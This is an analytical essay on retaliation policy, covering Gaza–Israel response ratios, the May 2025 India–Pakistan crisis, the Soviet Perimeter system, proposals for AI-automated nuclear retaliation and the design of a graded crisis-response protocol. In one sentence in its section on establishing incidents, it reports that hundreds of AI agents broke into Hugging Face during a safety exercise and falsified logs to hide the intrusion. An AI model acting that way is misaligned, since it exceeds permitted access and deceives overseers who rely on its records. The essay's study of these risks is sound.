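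A state can also be predictable on average without being predictable in every case. Berman and colleagues explain why a side might answer only some small attacks. Each response has a fixed cost, and uncertainty about whether a response will come forces the opponent to take precautions all the time. Responding only sometimes therefore discourages attacks just below a threshold without requiring an answer to every one. But it reassures the rival less, because the rival cannot tell whether a state that has not responded has let the attack go or is preparing to retaliate.

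Leaving a small attack unanswered does not always look weak. In *When to Appease and When to Punish*, Levine and Ohanian model a small attack that a larger one may follow. Letting the first attack pass reveals weakness in one outcome, where weak and strong defenders behave differently, but is a sign of strength in another, where they behave alike. A state that wants to ignore minor incidents may therefore do better to announce this before any occur, so that the policy does not look like a reaction to fear.

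### Gaza and Israel, 2007–2017

The long conflict between Israel and armed groups in Gaza has included enough exchanges to measure response ratios. Berman and colleagues used United Nations security reports from June 2007 to December 2017, timed to within five minutes. They used the weapons involved to estimate the harm each attack would typically cause, counting an injury as a fifth of a death. They then grouped the attacks into 1,168 episodes separated by at least 48 hours without an attack. Half the episodes lasted less than five hours. Only Gazan militants attacked in 14% of episodes and only Israel attacked in 32%, so nearly half passed without a reply.

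The harm each side did rose with the harm it had just suffered. In the simplest of the study's estimates, at low levels of violence, each extra unit of harm to Israel raised the harm Israel inflicted in its next turn by 5.42 units, and each extra unit of harm to Gaza raised the harm militants inflicted by 0.028 units. These figures combine the chance of replying, the size of the reply and any misperception. Their product is about 0.15, so any extra violence shrank by about 85% with each full round of retaliation.

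Exchanges therefore faded because the militants' replies increased so little, even though Israel answered at a ratio above five. If two equally capable states both answered at Israel's rate, the product of their ratios would be about 29. The result supports the mathematics of response ratios much more than it supports any particular ratio for nuclear powers.

The exchanges also subsided to low-level violence rather than peace. Both sides sometimes attacked even when they had suffered no recent harm, so complete quiet could not last. Berman and colleagues call this incomplete deterrence.

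Militants' replies also depended about as much on the Israeli attack before last as on the latest one, which would not be expected if they were answering only the latest. More importantly, Berman and colleagues left out Israel's three major military operations because they considered these planned campaigns rather than replies. The choice is defensible, but it means that the study's finding of little escalation does not cover the most violent periods.

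Some findings depend on the method. In April 2024 the study reported that Israel's Iron Dome missile defence had not changed how militants responded. By December Berman and colleagues had concluded that missile defence made militants respond less aggressively. Earlier research, which covered a different period and included the West Bank, had found that an attack provoked replies for more than a month. *Timing is Everything* (Klinenberg, Berman and Klor, 2025) shows that grouping attacks by day or week can distort such estimates and even reverse their direction.

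*Mostly Deterred* (Abrahams, Berman and colleagues, 2019), by an overlapping team, covers 2007 to 2014 and also finds short episodes of violence separated by quiet periods. It concludes that the evidence is strongly against the idea that retaliation keeps the conflict going.

After a decade of steady behaviour, Hamas launched an attack on 7 October 2023 that was far outside the earlier pattern, apparently after hiding for about two years how its view of the costs and benefits had changed. Lieberman (2025) argues in *Why Deterrence Failed on October 7, 2023?* that Israel's approach, which relied on the cumulative effect of repeated blows, had also failed in 2008–09, 2012, 2014 and 2021. A response rule can be well known and still fail if the rival's goals change, because nobody else can observe the rival's *g*.

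### India and Pakistan, May 2025

On 22 April 2025 gunmen killed 26 people at Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement and offered to join an investigation, but India refused. In May the two countries exchanged missile and drone strikes for four days. Yusuf and Zeb's *A Quarter Century of Nuclear South Asia* (2026) describes this as their sixth militarised crisis since their 1998 nuclear tests. The table follows the reconstruction in political scientist Christopher Clary's *Four Days in May* (Stimson Center, 2025) and McClafferty's interviews with 30 Indian and Pakistani experts and former officials.

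| Date | Main attack | Intended signal | How the other side saw it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 May | India hits nine sites it links to terrorists and no military targets | Punishment for Pahalgam, with no wish to escalate | Unprovoked aggression |
| Night of 7–8 May | Pakistan appears to send drones and missiles against 15 places in India | Unclear, because Pakistan denies the attack | A Pakistani counterattack |
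| 8 May | India attacks air-defence sites, including a radar in Lahore | A reply "in the same domain, with the same intensity" | Further aggression, against much larger cities |
| Early on 10 May | India hits air bases and radars at about 11 sites, including Nur Khan, close to the capital | India can strike where it hurts | Possibly a threat to nuclear command |
| 10 May | Pakistan launches missiles and drones and says it targeted 15 air bases | Pakistan has answered and restored deterrence | An attack that did limited damage |

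Both governments thought they were responding proportionately, but they disagreed about which act came first. India saw its strikes on 7 May as a reply to the massacre at Pahalgam, while Pakistan saw them as the first act. India told Pakistan over a military hotline that it was ready to stop, but for Pakistan, stopping then would have meant accepting an attack without answering it.

Pakistan's denial that it had sent drones made matters worse, because any Indian reply would seem disproportionate to people who believed the denial. Clary adds that even Pakistanis who believed India's account might not have thought strikes on Lahore and Karachi matched an attack on small Indian cities. Many Pakistanis may have judged intensity by the place attacked rather than by the weapons and targets, as India did.

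A response ratio also has no fixed meaning until both sides agree whether to measure what an attack was meant to do or what it did. Pakistan had apparently launched hundreds of drones, but Indian air defences stopped most of them and there was little damage on the ground. India's strikes on the air bases were far larger than the drone attack if judged by results, but closer to proportionate if judged by the number of drones launched.

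Restraint also carried a military risk. India left Pakistan's air defences alone on the first night to show that it did not want a wider war, which Ladwig (2026) treats as a trade-off between political signalling and protecting the force. Pakistan claimed to have shot down six Indian aircraft, and Clary finds supporting evidence for up to four. India's later attacks on air defences created another risk. Brookings' *Lessons for the next India-Pakistan war* warns that a military under such attack may mistake a limited strike for preparation for a larger one, and may mobilise earlier next time.

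McClafferty regards the strike on Nur Khan as the most serious risk of unintended escalation. The base is just over a mile from the organisation that handles Pakistan's nuclear planning. A former Indian officer told her that the choice of location was in a sense a message that India could reach anywhere, while others insisted that India had not meant to threaten nuclear facilities. Pakistan's foreign minister said, according to BusinessWorld, that the strike "left us with no option but to retaliate". That morning, news came that the prime minister had called a meeting of the authority that controls Pakistan's nuclear weapons. The defence minister denied this about three hours later.

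Accounts still differ on what India hit. Kimball (2026) writes in *AI and the Nuclear Balance of Terror* that India attacked infrastructure related to nuclear weapons. Clary finds no good evidence of a strike on a nuclear facility itself, and the Indian Air Force denied the most widespread rumour of such a strike.

Both sides nevertheless kept some signals clear. India did not mass ground forces for an invasion, which would have crossed one of Pakistan's nuclear red lines. According to *Pakistan’s New Logic of Limited War May Not Keep War Limited* (Faisal, Khan and Saadia, 2026), Pakistan held back its Babur cruise missile, which can carry a conventional or a nuclear warhead, because firing it might have suggested nuclear escalation. Leaving a weapon unused sent a simpler message than matching an opponent's intensity, and it did not require the two sides to agree on how to measure harm.

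The fighting ended on 10 May with a ceasefire that the two militaries agreed over their hotline, after American diplomats had carried messages between the governments. By then, Clary writes, neither side could have been sure "whose turn it was". He also notes that Pakistan seems to have agreed to stop before it could have known how much damage its last strikes had done. Its leaders may have cared more about responding than about doing equal harm. If so, a small but visible response might sometimes satisfy a government that wants to stop, which would favor low response ratios. The evidence for this is weak, however, because it comes from a single crisis in which outside pressure was heavy.

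Two days after the ceasefire, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, announced a new policy. India would answer any terrorist attack on its own terms, would not give in to nuclear threats, and would not distinguish between terrorists and the governments that sponsor them. The policy makes it fairly clear what kind of act would bring a response, but not how large the response would be. It also lets a small armed group start a war between two states, whether or not Pakistan's government ordered the attack. Baliga and colleagues consider this kind of provocateur, who benefits when the defender retaliates against somebody else.

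Pakistan rejects the idea that India has room for conventional strikes and keeps its nuclear threshold low enough to discourage them. But Dawn's *How South Asian military calculus has changed after May 2025* (2026) reports that, a year after the May 2025 confrontation, both sides had concluded that they could escalate with conventional weapons without crossing that threshold. One of McClafferty's interviewees expects the next confrontation to begin at the level of violence the last one reached on 10 May.

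## Automatic retaliation

India and Pakistan were able to stop fighting in May 2025 partly because their leaders chose each response and were free to stop responding. A state could make its threat more believable by giving up that freedom and building a machine that retaliates as soon as preset conditions are met. The Soviet Union came closest to building such a machine for nuclear weapons, but it appears to have left the last step to people.

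### How Perimeter worked

In the 1970s, Soviet designers looked for a way to retaliate even if a surprise attack killed the country's leaders and cut their communications. They developed Perimeter, often called Dead Hand. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) gave an early public account, based on interviews with Russians who had designed and operated the system.

Perimeter could do nothing until the leadership activated it. Podvig explains in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents* (2025) that Soviet missiles could not physically carry out a launch order in peacetime. If a warning looked serious, political and military leaders would hold a conference call and could send a "preliminary command" that opened the channels for a launch order. The same command authorised a reserve command post to order a launch itself under certain conditions. Because the preliminary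 command did not launch anything, leaders could send it before they were sure an attack was under way.

The system then used a network of light, radiation, seismic and pressure sensors to check for signs of nuclear explosions on Soviet soil (Horowitz, Scharre and Velez-Green, 2019, *A Stable Nuclear Future?*). If the sensors detected an explosion, the system checked whether it still had contact with the General Staff, the top military command. If contact was lost, authority to launch passed to a small crew in a protected bunker, bypassing the normal chain of command.

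Accounts differ on when the crew received its authority. Horowitz and colleagues describe a wait of 15 minutes to an hour beforehand, during which an order to halt could still arrive. IEEE Spectrum's *Russia's Doomsday Device Supposedly Still Active and Being Upgraded* quotes a Wired account in which the wait applied only if the line still worked, and the system shut down if that time passed with no further sign of attack. If the line was dead, authority passed to the crew at once. The difference matters because a wait gives engineers time to repair a line that has failed for a reason other than an attack.

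The last step was to launch command rockets, which carried radio transmitters instead of warheads. They would fly for about half an hour, passing over the missile fields and sending the launch order directly to the missiles. Blair describes a test on 13 November 1984 in which a rocket fired from the Kapustin Yar range relayed an order to a missile in Kazakhstan, which then flew to Kamchatka in the far east. American intelligence tracked both missiles and saw nothing unusual.

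### How automatic it was

Blair describes a small team that only had to carry out "certain mechanical procedures", with everything else automated. The American research organisation RAND likewise treats Dead Hand as a system that could launch without real-time orders from the national leadership. RAND lists Dead Hand falsely indicating an attack as one of three main paths to an accidental nuclear war with Russia.

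Podvig disagrees. Soviet documents convince him that the system never operated in a fully automatic mode. Someone in the chain of command would still have had to assess the situation, though he thinks outsiders don't know how much freedom the bunker crew had. Horowitz and colleagues report that some former Soviet officers recalled an active system, while others said the Soviet Union had studied a dead hand and perhaps developed one but never deployed it. Those who denied it was deployed may have been thinking of a version without a crew.

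A document from 1985 supports this reading. *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (Podvig, 2006) quotes Oleg Belyakov, who ran the Communist Party department responsible for the arms industry. Belyakov complained that officials had paid too little attention to a proposal for a fully automated retaliatory strike system, which leaders would switch on in a crisis "with a notification to the adversary". He probably would not have complained if the system tested a few months earlier already worked this way.

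The dispute is mostly about the crew's role. Blair and Podvig both describe a crew in the bunker, but it is unclear whether its members were supposed to use their own judgment or just follow a checklist. A crew that only followed a checklist would add very little to the sensors.

The Soviet Union did not tell the United States about Perimeter, even though a system cannot deter an adversary that does not know about it. According to former officers cited by Horowitz and colleagues, its purpose was to restrain the Soviet leadership. A leader who feared dying in the first minutes of a war had a reason to launch on an ambiguous warning. If retaliation would follow even if he died, he could wait to see whether the warning was true. If the officers are right, Perimeter would have made it easier to ride out an attack before retaliating, despite its reputation as a doomsday machine.

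### The case for an American version

Advocates of automatic retaliation argue that it makes a response certain, so an attacker gains nothing by killing the leaders. Suppose that destroying a capital would cut the chance of retaliation from 95% to 40%. An attacker who hopes to escape punishment then has a strong reason to target the capital. If a machine keeps the chance at 95% even if the leaders die, killing them doesn't help the attacker escape punishment, and it removes the people who could have agreed to a ceasefire.

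The American deterrence specialists Lowther and McGiffin (2019) applied this reasoning to the United States in *America Needs a “Dead Hand”*. They worried mainly that a president might have no time to decide, because hypersonic cruise missiles might arrive six minutes after launch and stealthy ones might escape detection until very late. They proposed an AI system that would detect an attack, choose among responses the president had approved beforehand and direct the forces.

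Lowther and McGiffin presented this as one of four options. The others were a force better able to survive a first strike, for example with missiles on trucks and trains; a policy of striking first on warning of an attack; and placing American missiles close enough to rivals to put them under the same time pressure. They wrote that their main concern was not which option the United States chose. A month later, O'Brien (2019) argued against an American dead hand in *Whither Skynet?*.

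Lowther and McGiffin's follow-up about five years later, *America Needs a Dead Hand More than Ever* in War on the Rocks, was firmer and more specific. A new president would go through possible attacks with advisers in peacetime and choose a response to each. In manual mode, the system would show the president the earlier choice that best fitted the attack. In automatic mode, it would match the attack to the closest choice and authorise the response itself. The president would turn on automatic mode in a crisis and tell the adversary it was on, much as Belyakov had suggested.

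The peacetime rehearsal is a good idea, because presidents do not take part in the regular nuclear exercises and a choice made over several days with advisers is likely to be better than one made in ten minutes. But manual mode provides the same benefits. Automatic mode adds only a response when the president is dead, out of reach or out of time, and it removes the president's chance to notice that the warning is false or that the attack fits none of the rehearsed cases.

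The proposed system would also act earlier than Perimeter. Perimeter required nuclear explosions on Soviet territory and a loss of communication with the General Staff. Automatic mode would launch on warning, while the incoming weapons were still in flight, without a decision by the president. Lowther and McGiffin would reduce the danger by requiring several differently designed algorithms to agree and by keeping the separate radar and satellite checks. But agreement would offer little protection if all the algorithms received the same corrupted data, as they would have in November 1979.

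It is hard to tell whether Perimeter ever deterred anyone. Lowther and McGiffin write that the United States learned of it and then signalled through its nuclear doctrine that it would not target Soviet leaders directly. That would be the best historical evidence for their case. But ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* reports that when the journalist Nicholas Thompson told James Woolsey, a former CIA director, about the system, Woolsey replied that he hoped the Soviets were "more sensible than that". He may have been discreet, but his answer does not suggest that Perimeter had shaped American policy.

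### Testing whether automatic threats work better

Because there are so few historical cases, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026), in *Delegating Destruction*, tested automatic threats with survey experiments in Britain. They reasoned that whether a nuclear attack would be suicidal does not affect a computer's decision unless it is programmed to. A leader who hands the decision to a computer can therefore make a threat that nobody would believe if a person had to carry it out.

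Participants read a scenario set in 2030 in which Russia has invaded Estonia, a NATO member. President Putin threatens to launch at least one nuclear weapon at targets in Britain and elsewhere in Europe as soon as NATO uses missiles or strike aircraft against Russian forces in Estonia. In one version Putin would make the final decision, while in the other Russian AI would launch automatically if warning systems detected NATO missiles or strike aircraft. British and American intelligence confirm the threat in both versions, and in the automated one they also confirm that the system is on.

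Schwartz and Horowitz ran the experiment three times. The table compares the automated threat with the one that left the decision to Putin.

| Date and participants | Perceived chance of Russian nuclear use if NATO crosses the red line | Views on crossing it |
|---|---|---|
| September 2023, 800 UK citizens | 12.3 percentage points higher | 20% strongly opposed, against 10.9% |
| February 2024, about 1,060 UK citizens | Higher | More opposition, but not statistically significant |
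| October 2024, 117 UK members of Parliament | No difference (about 39% in both versions) | Support about 9 points lower |

After the 2023 survey, Schwartz and Horowitz dropped the sentences stating that a computer, or Putin, would make the final decision, because a real system might include an override. The public still found the automated threat more credible, but its effect on people's willingness to cross the line could no longer be distinguished from chance. Even in 2023, between 42% and 47% of participants supported crossing the line, depending on the version.

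Members of Parliament were less willing to defy the automated threat, even though they did not think Russia was more likely to carry it out. Schwartz and Horowitz suggest that the politicians may have felt less sure of their estimates when nobody could bargain with the computer, or may have thought a frightening new machine would make a retreat easier to explain to voters. The experiment cannot separate these explanations. Each politician also read both versions, in random order, so some may have guessed which comparison the researchers cared about, although earlier research suggests that such designs are usually sound.

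Another result from the 2023 survey weakens the case for automation. When the threat was automated, participants put the chance that Russia would use nuclear weapons by mistake, even if NATO held back, more than 13 points higher. Automation therefore made restraint seem more dangerous by about as much as it did defiance, and a threat deters only by making defiance seem more dangerous than restraint. Schwartz and Horowitz point out that fear of an accident might persuade a target to give way. That makes sense if Russia would then switch the machine off, but less so if the machine would stay on. Members of Parliament saw no difference in the risk of accidents between automated and non-automated threats.

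The scenario also leaves out the hardest part of making such a threat, proving that the machine exists. In a later article, *Putting Armageddon on Autopilot*, Schwartz and Horowitz (2026) accept that a state would be unlikely to show its source code to an enemy who might find a weakness in it, and that leaders would be tempted to bluff. Horowitz and colleagues compare the problem to a game of chicken, in which two drivers head straight for each other and the first to swerve loses. If a driver tears out the steering wheel but cannot throw it out of the window for the other driver to see, he has lost control without giving the other driver more reason to swerve.

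The threat in the experiment also protected a conquest. If automation makes threats more believable, it does so for an invader as well as for a state that only wants to deter an attack.

### The risk of an accidental launch

A simple calculation shows what a state might pay for the added credibility. Suppose that its warning system produces five serious false alarms a year, and that each has a 1 in 1,000 chance of passing every automatic check. Over 50 years there are 250 such alarms, and the chance that at least one causes a launch is

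1 − 0.999²⁵⁰ ≈ 22%.

If a person reviews the alarms that pass and stops nine in ten of them, the chance of a mistaken launch falls to 1 in 10,000 per alarm and about 2.5% over 50 years. If two rivals both remove the person, the chance that at least one launches by mistake over 50 years is about 39%.

Removing the person therefore adds almost 20 percentage points to the risk. If accidental and deliberate nuclear wars are equally bad, the machine is worthwhile only if it lowers the chance of a deliberate attack by at least as much. It can do that only if the rival had roughly a one in five chance or more of attacking within 50 years while people still controlled retaliation. A state that already has submarines its rival cannot find would struggle to show that the chance was this high.

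All these inputs are invented, and the result depends heavily on how the state uses the machine. If it is on for only two weeks a year and alarms are no more frequent in those weeks, the 50-year risk without a human check falls to about 1%. But leaders would switch it on in a crisis, when forces are moving, hackers are active and communications are most likely to fail. The calculation also treats each alarm as independent, but a design flaw that lets one false alarm through will probably let the next similar one through.

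The human check could also be weaker than assumed. A bunker crew that has lost contact with everyone has little evidence beyond what the machine provides. If the crew stops only half of the alarms that reach it, the 50-year risk is about 12%. Soviet designers had a much stricter standard for unauthorised launches. According to Podvig, they wanted the probability to be comparable to that of a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid.

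What triggers an automatic retaliation system matters as much as who checks it. *An Overview of Catastrophic AI Risks* (Hendrycks, Mazeika and Woodside, 2023) says that Soviet protocol in 1983 called for a nuclear counterstrike on a warning like the one Stanislav Petrov judged to be false. Podvig's research suggests instead that the General Staff would normally have waited for nuclear explosions before seeking a launch order, and that the leaders could have refused to give one even then. But Hendrycks and colleagues are right that a machine programmed to retaliate on warning alone could have started a war that night, because it would not have waited for explosions or an order.

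### When two automatic systems meet

The calculation so far covers only the first mistaken launch. If the other side also retaliates automatically, its sensors detect a real attack and its system responds without any further error. Hendrycks and colleagues call the result a "flash war", after the stock market's flash crash of 2010, when trading algorithms reacting to each other helped wipe out about a trillion dollars in minutes. The market soon recovered. States could copy the circuit breakers that exchanges use to halt trading, but a pause would not recall missiles already launched.

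Critch and Tsimerman (2025) describe how a war of this kind could start with conventional forces in *A Taxonomy of Omnicidal Futures Involving Artificial Intelligence*. In their fictional scenario, states use fleets of millions of drones to defend their borders and program red lines into them. During negotiations, leaders tighten these rules to look tough. Each rule covers little at first, but the counterattacks are too strong, so each one crosses another of the opponent's red lines. Leaders who want to reverse the process find it technically difficult and fear looking weak. The scenario is meant to show that such a path exists, and the paper doesn't include an estimate of how likely it is.

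Suppose both sides automatically answer every attack with one that is 1.5 times as large, and each reply takes two minutes. If a stray drone does 1 unit of damage, the tenth reply, 20 minutes later, does about 58. If leaders took 12 hours over each reply, it would take five days to get that far. In May 2025, American diplomats and a military hotline helped bring about a ceasefire in less time than that.

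Even a rule that keeps each reply smaller than the attack may fail if the two sides measure attacks differently, as India and Pakistan did. Suppose one state's rule is to answer any drone that crosses its border by destroying the base it came from. The other state keeps nuclear-capable missiles at that base, and its rule is to treat any attack there as an attack on its nuclear forces. Each rule might pass its own government's tests, but together they turn a navigation error into a nuclear crisis. Neither side can discover this in advance if both keep their rules secret.

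Schwartz and Horowitz warn that a hostile government or a terrorist group could hack an automated system to start a war between its enemies.

Governments have already considered automatic retaliation in cyberspace. Hendrycks and colleagues cite a 2014 leak about MonsterMind, a program that the US National Security Agency was developing to detect and block cyberattacks. According to the leak, the program might later strike back without human involvement.

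### Why leaders may refuse

These dangers may remain hypothetical if, as Schwartz and Horowitz expect, most leaders keep the decision for themselves. The Soviet record supports this view. Soviet leaders had the technology for much of a doomsday machine and feared an American first strike, but they kept control of activation, and a proposal for a fully automatic mode never won enough support. Lowther and McGiffin concede that it may seem implausible for an American president to choose responses in advance.

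Leaders who do accept such a system will probably want a way to turn it off. An off switch makes the threat less certain, because a rival can hope to frighten, persuade or deceive whoever controls it. Without one, a government that agreed to a ceasefire or discovered an error could not stop the machine from firing. Real systems are therefore likely to be less automatic than their owners claim.

Leaders who expect to lose control anyway may care less about keeping it. Horowitz and colleagues think that states unsure they could retaliate after a nuclear attack will accept more risk from automation. They cite Chinese officials who worried more about missing a real attack than about a false alarm. Schwartz and Horowitz add that leaders who are losing a conventional war may also accept more risk, and that autocrats who distrust their officers might prefer a machine to a general. Hendrycks and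 colleagues describe how armed forces could gradually hand over decisions to AI because each fears being slower than its rivals. Their example is a leader who accepts a 10% chance of catastrophe to avoid a 99% chance of defeat.

A state that fears losing its leaders can guarantee a response without automating it. Schwartz and Horowitz recommend strengthening second-strike forces, which reduces the temptation to automate. A government can also name successors and predelegate the authority to retaliate. Blair reports that American commanders held such authority from the 1950s until at least the mid-1980s, for use if they lost contact with national leaders and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil. He wanted the president to withdraw it, because people with delegated authority can also start a war by mistake. But a commander can wait, try another radio or doubt that an explosion was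 an attack. If the government announces who would take over and what kind of attack they would answer, a rival knows that killing the president would not prevent retaliation, even without a machine that can order it.

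## Designing a graded response protocol

A government that leaves decisions about retaliation to humans can still make retaliation predictable by writing down the procedure its officials will follow and publishing the outline. Such a protocol could have nine steps. Officials detect an incident, classify it, establish who caused it and whether it was intended, and contact the other side. They then choose a response from a menu with an upper limit, get authorisation from someone senior enough for the case, announce the act and its limit, pause, and stop once the conditions they stated beforehand are met.

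Officials should classify an incident by its effect and keep the response small until they know more about the cause. Sisson's *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain* divides a crisis caused by military AI into four phases: initiation, action, effect and response. Initiation is the cause, which may be an error in the AI model, natural interference with a signal, an unauthorised act or a government's deliberate decision. The action is what the system does, and the effect is the damage. The injured state can see the action and the effect but not the initiation, since a vessel that fires because of a software fault looks the same as one that fires on orders. The response may involve more AI systems, which can also fail and start the sequence again.

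### Agreed rules of behaviour

Officials can recognise an incident more easily if both sides have agreed what normal behaviour looks like. The United States and the Soviet Union did this in their 1972 Incidents at Sea Agreement, after their ships had bumped one another and made threatening manoeuvres in the late 1960s. The agreement is a confidence-building measure (an exchange of information or an agreed practice that lowers the risk of misunderstanding between rivals) and does not limit weapons. According to the Federation of American Scientists, it forbids simulated attacks, requires surveillance ships to keep a safe distance, and calls for three to five days' notice of actions that could endanger ships or aircraft. Naval attachés pass on reports of incidents, and the two sides meet every year to review them.

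Pedrozo (2012) reports that incidents fell from 100 to 40 a year within two years. Relations between the superpowers were improving anyway, so the agreement may not explain the whole drop, and Horowitz describes its effect on the risk of accidental conflict as mild. But the annual meetings continued when relations worsened. The Naval Historical Foundation's *We Are Not Hearing About Any Fiftieth Anniversary INCSEA Celebrations* (2022) recounts how an American legal adviser argued in 1980 that the meeting was the right place to seek redress for violations. The delegation went to Moscow and raised the violations, but declined the lavish social events. American and Russian delegations were still meeting in July 2019, according to the U.S. Navy's *INCSEA 2019 Statement* (2019).

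The agreement has gaps. It covers only the high seas, and in 1988 Soviet ships rammed two American warships in disputed waters off Crimea. In March 2023 a Russian fighter dumped fuel near an American drone over the Black Sea and then struck it. Shugart (2024) points out in *Uncrewed but Confident* that this would have violated the agreement if the drone had carried a crew. A 2014 memorandum between the United States and China also appears to exclude uncrewed warships. It includes an instruction to commanders not to shine lasers at people, but nothing about blinding a vessel's sensors or jamming its control link.

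In *AI and International Stability* (2021), a report from the Center for a New American Security, Horowitz and Scharre proposed a similar agreement for autonomous systems. Rules about outward behaviour avoid much of the problem of checking code, because anyone nearby can see how a rival's drone behaves even though they can't inspect its software. The proposal includes notice of deployments in disputed areas, markings that show how autonomous a vessel is, and zones that such vessels would stay out of. Horowitz now expects such an agreement to work best in peacetime. Little design work exists, though Founders Pledge's *Developing Guardrails for Military AI Risks* describes a workshop on the subject, supported by a grant from one of its funds. One participant believed that people had spent more hours on the subject that day than in all the time before.

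CNAS also suggests that a state could declare that its autonomous vessels will never fire first but will fire back. If every state did this, these vessels could start a fight only by mistake. For example, one might mistake a flare for an attack and fire, and a rival's vessel, now actually under attack, would fire back. Colin Kahl, a former Pentagon official who replies to Sisson in the same publication, would instead require a person to authorise any use of weapons in peacetime encounters. For vessels without crews, his rule is safer, because waiting for a decision puts the vessel at risk but no crew.

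### Establishing what happened

AI can combine radar tracks, radio signals and video faster than people can, and detect when a ship stops transmitting. Detection fails if a faulty sensor or a deception makes it look as though an incident happened when none did, or if nobody notices a real one. A cyber intrusion is more likely to go unnoticed than a sinking. As with any human check on AI, officers need some evidence that has not passed through the software.

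Software may suggest how to classify an incident and list the supporting facts, but an officer should decide. Classification fails when the two sides classify the same event differently, as India and Pakistan did in May 2025, or when officers pick a class because it permits the response they want. Kahl proposes that the United States and China agree on a list of failure types and on definitions of terms such as "unauthorized disruption". Classes based on facts that both sides can check, such as the number of deaths and whether the target had a crew, would be harder to dispute.

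It is easier to establish who carried out an attack than whether they intended it. A hull and a radar track may prove who owned a vessel without showing whether anyone ordered it to fire. Sun Chenghao, a Chinese security scholar who also replies to Sisson, wants militaries to log every time an AI system does something its operators did not expect. A state with such a log could show that its vessels had made the same mistake before.

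However, a government could unknowingly share false logs if an AI system had altered them. VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* relays a report that nearly 700 agents built with OpenAI models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face during a safety exercise and tried to hide the break-in by falsifying logs.

The owner's next actions are harder to fake. If it recalls every vessel of the same type, its rival can watch them leave. Suppose the injured state thinks a malfunction and a deliberate order are equally likely, and expects a recall after 90% of malfunctions but only 30% of ordered attacks. A recall then lowers the probability of a deliberate order from 50% to 25%. If there is no recall by the deadline, the probability rises to about 88%. But if the owner's bureaucracy is so slow that only half of malfunctions lead to a recall in time, it rises only to about 58%. Officials therefore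 need a realistic idea of how fast the other government works before they set a deadline. AI can track the recall and compare the vessel's behaviour with earlier incidents, but it should not judge intent.

### Contacting the other side

Kahl and others want direct communication to begin as soon as an AI system does something its owner did not intend. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Crossed Wires and Rising Escalations* (2026) describes an exercise in Geneva that shows how such communication can fail. Four fictional nuclear-armed states faced a crisis as their communications broke down, starting with damage to undersea cables. The players increasingly struggled to tell deliberate deception from technical failure.

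A hotline also needs officials on both sides who are willing to answer it. China suspended its military hotline with the United States in August 2022, after the speaker of the House of Representatives visited Taiwan. The two countries agreed to restore it in November 2023 but have made little use of it since, according to UA.News' *US and China agree to develop crisis communication*. In February 2023, Chinese officials refused American calls about a suspected spy balloon. The Straits Times' *US, China security experts propose nuclear-style safeguards for AI risks* cites the scholar Carla Freeman's explanation that nobody in the Chinese system wants to talk until the top leaders have agreed on a response, which may take days.

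In the same article, Tianjiao Jiang of Fudan University proposes a hotline on which a government could describe an AI operation as accidental, unauthorised or still under investigation. "Still under investigation" will often be the only honest answer in the first hour. A duty officer authorised to say so could do it without committing the leadership to anything.

AI may translate messages and help check that they are genuine, but it should not speak for a government. A Russian prankster once posed as the UN secretary-general in a call with Andrzej Duda, then Poland's president, and AI-generated voices make such tricks easier. Participants at the Geneva workshop wanted cryptographic proof of identity at every stage of a message. Kahl suggests that both sides agree on checks for text and voice and promise not to fake official communications.

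The Institute for Security and Technology has also designed a last-resort network called CATALINK for the leaders of all nuclear-armed states, some of whom have no direct line to one another. A leader would type a text message on a simple device called the Puck. An interface called the Broker would choose a route for the message, and a permanently active mesh network would carry it over several wavelengths, so it could still get through if some links failed. CATALINK is still a blueprint and would not make a reluctant government reply.

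In September 2026 the United States and China agreed to set up a channel for AI-related incidents and to sign a memorandum on military crisis communication, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026). The two countries still have to decide which incidents would require a call. In mid-November Kommersant's *SCMP*, relaying the South China Morning Post, reported that talks on the memorandum were moving slowly because the Pentagon, the White House and the State Department disagreed about its scope.

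### Choosing, authorising and announcing a response

The table is only an illustration of what a menu might look like. It leaves out nuclear attacks, which no menu of this kind could cover.

| Visible effect | Upper limit if the cause is unknown or accidental | Upper limit if the attack was deliberate | Who authorises |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous approach or jamming, with no damage | Protest, and complaint at the annual review | The same, plus escorts for ships in the area | Fleet commander |
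| Loss of an uncrewed system | Demand for compensation | Disabling one similar uncrewed system | Defence minister |
| Deaths, or loss of a crewed vessel | Seizure of the system responsible, and demand for compensation | Disabling one comparable vessel | Head of government |
| Damage to nuclear forces or their command links | Blocking the system responsible, and demand for an explanation | One conventional strike on a military target with no nuclear role | Head of government, after consulting military and diplomatic advisers |

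Crews could still defend themselves against an attacking vessel. The menu covers only later responses, so none of them is urgent. Its limits also keep each response smaller than the attack that prompted it, which allows an exchange to die out.

Kimball worries that algorithms will give commanders under pressure lists of options that leave out more creative solutions. People should therefore write the menu of responses in peacetime and include apologies, inquiries and compensation. During a crisis, AI may remove options that exceed the upper limit, estimate damage and flag targets that have a nuclear role. The menu fails if leaders treat the upper limit as the expected response. Making the mildest option the default and requiring written reasons for anything stronger would help prevent this.

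Accidents should also carry a penalty, because otherwise attackers will claim that deliberate attacks were accidents. The owner of a system that causes harm could pay compensation and keep that type of system out of the area until both sides have reviewed the incident, whether or not anyone intended the harm. An attacker would then gain less by disguising an attack as an accident, and the injured state could act without first proving intent.

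Authorisation fails if the right person can't be reached or approves requests without scrutinising them. The protocol should name deputies for every level, and if none of them is available, the response should wait. AI's only role in this step is to transmit the request.

The announcement should name the target, the reason for the response, its limit and what would end the matter. AI may translate it, but a person who knows both languages should check the result. The announcement fails if a government denies what it has done, as Pakistan did in May 2025.

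### Pauses, circuit breakers and firebreaks

A pause gives both governments time to check the facts before anyone acts again. The best-known model for an automatic pause is the stock market's circuit breaker. After the 1987 crash, the New York Stock Exchange introduced breakers that halted all trading when a major index moved too fast. In the flash crash of 6 May 2010, the Dow Jones index was down more than 9% at one point. The Center for Ethics and the Rule of Law's *Preventing a flash war* traces the crash to a large sale of stock-index futures, which trading algorithms then passed rapidly back and forth as prices fell. Human investors deepened the fall by selling too. The markets later added breakers for individual stocks.

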